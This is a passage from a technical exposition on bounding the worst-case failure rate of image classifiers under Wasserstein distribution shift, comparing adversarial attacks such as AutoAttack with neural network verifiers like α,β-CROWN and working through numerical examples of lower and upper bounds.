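| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% |

The worst-case failure rate is therefore at least 87.1% at order 1, 74.8% at order 2 and 44.5% at infinite order. At order 1, the shift causes the classifier to get about 72% of the images wrong that it had classified correctly, and it moves those images by an average of at most 11.2/255. At infinite order, no image can move farther than 8/255, and AutoAttack found new errors within that distance for only 29% of the images.

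Le and colleagues give averages for each dataset. These come from their own search:

| Dataset | Networks | Budget | Average accuracy, order 1 | Average accuracy, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 17.97% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 2.80% | 9.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 8.84% | 17.71% |

Over all 18 networks, the averages are 12.6% at order 1 and 22.4% at order 2. One CIFAR-10 network, a 2016 classifier without robust training, falls to zero accuracy at both orders. The most robust CIFAR-10 network keeps 28.53% accuracy at order 1 and 42.57% at order 2.

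At order 2, no other search gave a lower accuracy than Le and colleagues' search for any of the 18 networks. At order 1, the Wasserstein gradient attack lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to 0.00%, while Le and colleagues' search left 2.03% and 1.30%. No verifier is needed to show that zero accuracy is the worst case, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

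Some of the search's advantage may come from using pixel values that no image can display. As published, the search has no step that keeps pixel values between black and white, whereas AutoAttack does. Le and colleagues define the failure region over all real-valued inputs, so the lower bounds are valid for that region but could be too high for one limited to displayable images.

Ranking networks by lower bounds is also risky. Two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one from Xu and colleagues and one from Cui and colleagues, swap ranks when the order changes. At infinite order, the lowest accuracies found are 65.84% for Xu's and 67.84% for Cui's, but at order 2 they are 40.76% and 35.17%. Xu's network may resist an order-2 shift better. But at infinite order, Le and colleagues' search left it with 72.13% accuracy, more than 6 points above the minimum-margin attack's figure, so the search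 may just be bad at finding this network's nearest errors.

### Why AutoAttack is strongest only at infinite order

AutoAttack combines four attacks and is a standard test of robustness at a fixed radius. Under infinite-order Wasserstein shift with a budget of 8/255, the worst-case failure probability depends only on whether each input has an error within that radius, so an error at 7.9/255 counts as much as one at 1/255. The four attacks together miss fewer of these errors than one short search.

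At orders 1 and 2, the adversary also needs the error to be close. If the nearest error is 2/255 away and the attack returns one at 8/255, moving the image to the returned error uses four times as much of the budget as necessary at order 1 and 16 times as much at order 2. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, without searching for a closer error.

Le and colleagues ran AutoAttack at both 8/255 and 32/255 and refined its errors, but this fixes only part of the problem. The refinement moves along one line, which may not be the shortest route to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and 10 units away in Euclidean distance. A line at 45 degrees to the shortest route crosses it after 14.1 units, so the distance used at order 1 is still 41% too large, and the squared distance used at order 2 is twice as large as necessary.

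For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AutoAttack took 104 minutes and Le and colleagues' search took 4 minutes. An analyst with time to run both could include all the errors they find in the linear program, since extra candidates can raise the lower bound but never reduce it.

### Proving that a ball contains no errors

A verifier takes an image and a radius and tries to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the ball of that radius around the image. Repeating this at different radii gives a certified radius. Le and colleagues report no certified radii for their 18 networks, so the upper bounds for the ResNet-18 above remain at 100%.

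A tiny network shows how verifiers work and why they can fail. Suppose the input x can be anything between −1 and 1, and the correct label's lead is

0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where two separate hidden units compute the same value. The two terms cancel, so the lead is always 0.3 and the network never fails.

The crudest method finds a range for each unit separately. Both outputs are between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7. This negative bound proves nothing, because the method allows one unit to output 0 while the other outputs 1.

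*Bound propagation* instead encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network. Here ReLU(x) is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1, and at most (x + 1)/2. The lead is therefore at least 0.3 + αx − (x + 1)/2. The best choice, α = 1/2, cancels the terms in x and gives −0.2. This bound is closer to the true value, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that the lead stays positive. The verifier α-CROWN searches for the best values of α across a whole network.

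*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both units output x, and if x is at most 0, both output 0. The lead is 0.3 in both cases, which completes a proof that was not possible with the lines alone.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics card. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that branch and bound gives a definite answer for a ReLU network if it has enough time, whereas bound propagation alone returns only "verified" or "unknown".

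### What verifiers could do in 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks in an annual competition are a good guide to what is practical. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and a tool gets 100 seconds per image. The vision transformers are much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters, and their benchmark allows each pixel value to change by only 1/255. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its tests change just one pixel.

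An analyst can't learn from the competition what share of ordinary images a verifier would certify, because the organizers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark made the test harder by removing images that simple bound propagation could already verify. The benchmark's networks were also trained with simple bound propagation, which usually makes a network easier to verify than training only against attacks does.

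α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of 12 other tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For smaller networks it still uses mixed-integer programs, with ranges from bound propagation. Recent improvements to its branching have been modest. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a better choice of which unit to split raised the number of TinyImageNet proofs that needed branching from 116 to 117, and cut the average time from 26 to 23 seconds. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports more proofs on networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

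In that study, α,β-CROWN reported only errors that a gradient attack had found before branch and bound began. This suggests that loose proofs cause more of the gap than missed errors, at least for these networks. But the unsolved cases could contain errors that both methods missed, and Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver found errors that a strong gradient attack had missed.

Larger radii are harder to verify because more units can change sign. For attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, the verifier in *FocusBranch* (2026) succeeded on 99.8% of candidate cases with three changed pixels but 86.6% with five, although it had up to half an hour for most of them.

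Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation works well in the maximum norm but often poorly in the Euclidean norm. Bounding each coordinate separately replaces a Euclidean ball with a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image.

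Semidefinite programs describe round sets much better, but they become too slow above roughly 10,000 units. Chiu and colleagues built a faster version into bound propagation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 points over earlier methods, and by 27 to 63.5 points with branch and bound. Randomized smoothing can handle larger networks in the Euclidean norm, but its radii apply only to the smoothed classifier.

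All of these proofs depend on the software being correct. One benchmark in the 2025 competition contains only networks with hidden errors that standard attacks struggle to find, so any tool that claims a proof there has a bug. Rounding is a subtler problem because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, an input very close to the boundary can count as an error in one program and as correct in another. Le and colleagues refine their errors to lie close to the boundary, but moving them slightly farther from it would barely affect a finite-order bound.

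### Trying the cheap verifier first

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, save time by running a fast verifier on every image and a slower one only where the fast one fails. An image counts as certified if any verifier succeeds, which is safe because each proof is valid on its own.

They tested two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units, at a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm. The slower verifier, a semidefinite program, certified 88% of images for both networks but took 329 minutes per image on average. The faster verifier, a linear program, certified 82% for the network trained with a similar linear method and only 42% for the other. The cascade certified 88% for both and took 59 and 191 minutes per image. Loosening the semidefinite program at first and tightening it only when necessary reduced these times to 42 and 134 minutes. Dropping the constraints and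 steps that helped little reduced them further, to 35 and 111 minutes.

For the first network, an attack found errors for 12% of images. The cascade certified the other 88%, so the pointwise robust failure rate is exactly 12%. For the second network, the attack found errors for 10%, so the rate is between 10% and 12%.

In a harder test, the computationally intensive verifier certified only 22% of images, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. The cascade certified 36%. The attack showed that at most 48% could be robust, which left 12% undecided.

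### How wide is the bracket?

Suppose the ten distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 are attack distances, and every certified radius is half as long. An order-1 budget of 0.1 lets the ten inputs move a total distance of 1. The attack distances show that the worst-case failure rate is at least 38%, as before. The first four certified radii, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, add up to 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 moves nine-tenths of an input at radius 0.5. The worst-case failure rate is therefore at most 49%.

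As with a Lipschitz constant that is twice as large as necessary, halving every radius has the same effect on the upper bound as doubling the budget. To see why, suppose each radius is d/k, where d is the attack distance and k is any factor of at least 1. A plan that moves a share w of the probability from each input to failure fits the budget if

sum of w × (d/k)^p ≤ ε^p.

Multiplying both sides by k^p gives

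sum of w × d^p ≤ (kε)^p,

which is the condition for the attack distances with a budget of kε. The two problems allow the same plans and so have the same highest failure rate. At infinite order, d/k ≤ ε is the same condition as d ≤ kε. If F(ε) is the rate calculated from attack distances, and every radius is at least d/k, then

F(ε) ≤ worst-case failure rate ≤ F(kε).

For the ten inputs with k = 2 and a budget of 0.1, the brackets are:

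| Order | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 49% |
| 2 | 23.75% | 38% |
| Infinite | 10% | 20% |

At a finite order p, the failure rate is a concave function of ε^p, so multiplying the budget ε by k multiplies the added failures by at most k^p. The factor is smaller if the distances have a positive density near zero and the budget is small, because added failures then grow as ε^(p/(p + 1)). In that case, doubling the budget multiplies them by about 1.41 at order 1, 1.59 at order 2 and 2 at infinite order.

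*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured k on ten MNIST images. The attack distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to be easy to verify. With the ten attack distances above and an order-1 budget of 0.1, k = 1.5 gives an upper bound of 44% and k = 5 gives 69.5%. The measurements used older verifiers without branch and bound, so current tools should do better on networks of that size.

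Maleki and Adibi's results bound the worst-case failure rate of a trained network from both sides. For the network with linear training, the certified accuracy was 88% at radius 0.1, 82% at 0.2 and 78% at 0.25. With an order-1 budget of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is at most 20%. This bound counts the 12% of images not certified at 0.1 as failures that use none of the budget. The 6% certified at 0.1 but not at 0.2 must move at least 0.1, which uses 0.006, and the remaining 0.004 can move at most another 2% by 0.2. The failure rate is at least 10%, because the attack found errors within 0.1 for 12% of the images, and moving 10% of the images that far uses the whole budget. Using the actual attack distances would probably raise the lower bound, since many are likely to be shorter than 0.1. Both bounds are for the test images, and extending them to the population requires a margin for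 sampling error.

### Where more verification helps

A longer radius does not always lower the upper bound. The radii for the ten inputs give a threshold distance of 0.5 at order 1. The table shows the upper bound if a verifier proves the full attack distance for some inputs and leaves the other radii unchanged.

| Inputs with improved radii | Old radius | New radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
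| None | | | 49% |
| The input at attack distance 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 47% |
| The input at 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |
| The input at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% |
| One of the inputs at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 49% |
| Both inputs at 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 44.5% |
| All four inputs at 2 and 3 | 1 and 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 49% |

Below the threshold distance t, raising one radius from r to r′ lowers the order-1 bound by at least the input's weight times (r′ − r)/t. Raising the radius of the input at 0.5 lowers the bound most, because that radius can rise by 0.25. Raising the radius of one of the inputs at 1 does not lower the bound, since the adversary moves the other instead.

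If the verifier proves the full distances of the inputs at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the upper bound falls to 38% and meets the lower bound. The other six radii can stay at half the attack distances because they are already at least 0.5.

An analyst can therefore run the attack first, calculate the threshold distance from its results, and use a fast verifier to certify the farther images only up to that distance. The analyst can then run a slower verifier on the images near or below the threshold. If it can't certify one of those images up to the image's attack distance, a closer error may exist, and a stronger attack might find it and raise the lower bound instead.

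When a verifier runs out of time, the image keeps the largest radius already proved. If no radius has been proved, the image's radius is set to zero and the upper bound counts it as a failure, while the lower bound still uses its attack distance. If the verifier proves nothing for the input at attack distance 0.5, whose radius would have been 0.25, the upper bound rises from 49% to 54%. If it proves nothing for an input at attack distance 3, the bound rises to 59%, because that input now counts as a failure without being moved, and the adversary could not otherwise have moved it to failure within the allowed Wasserstein distance.
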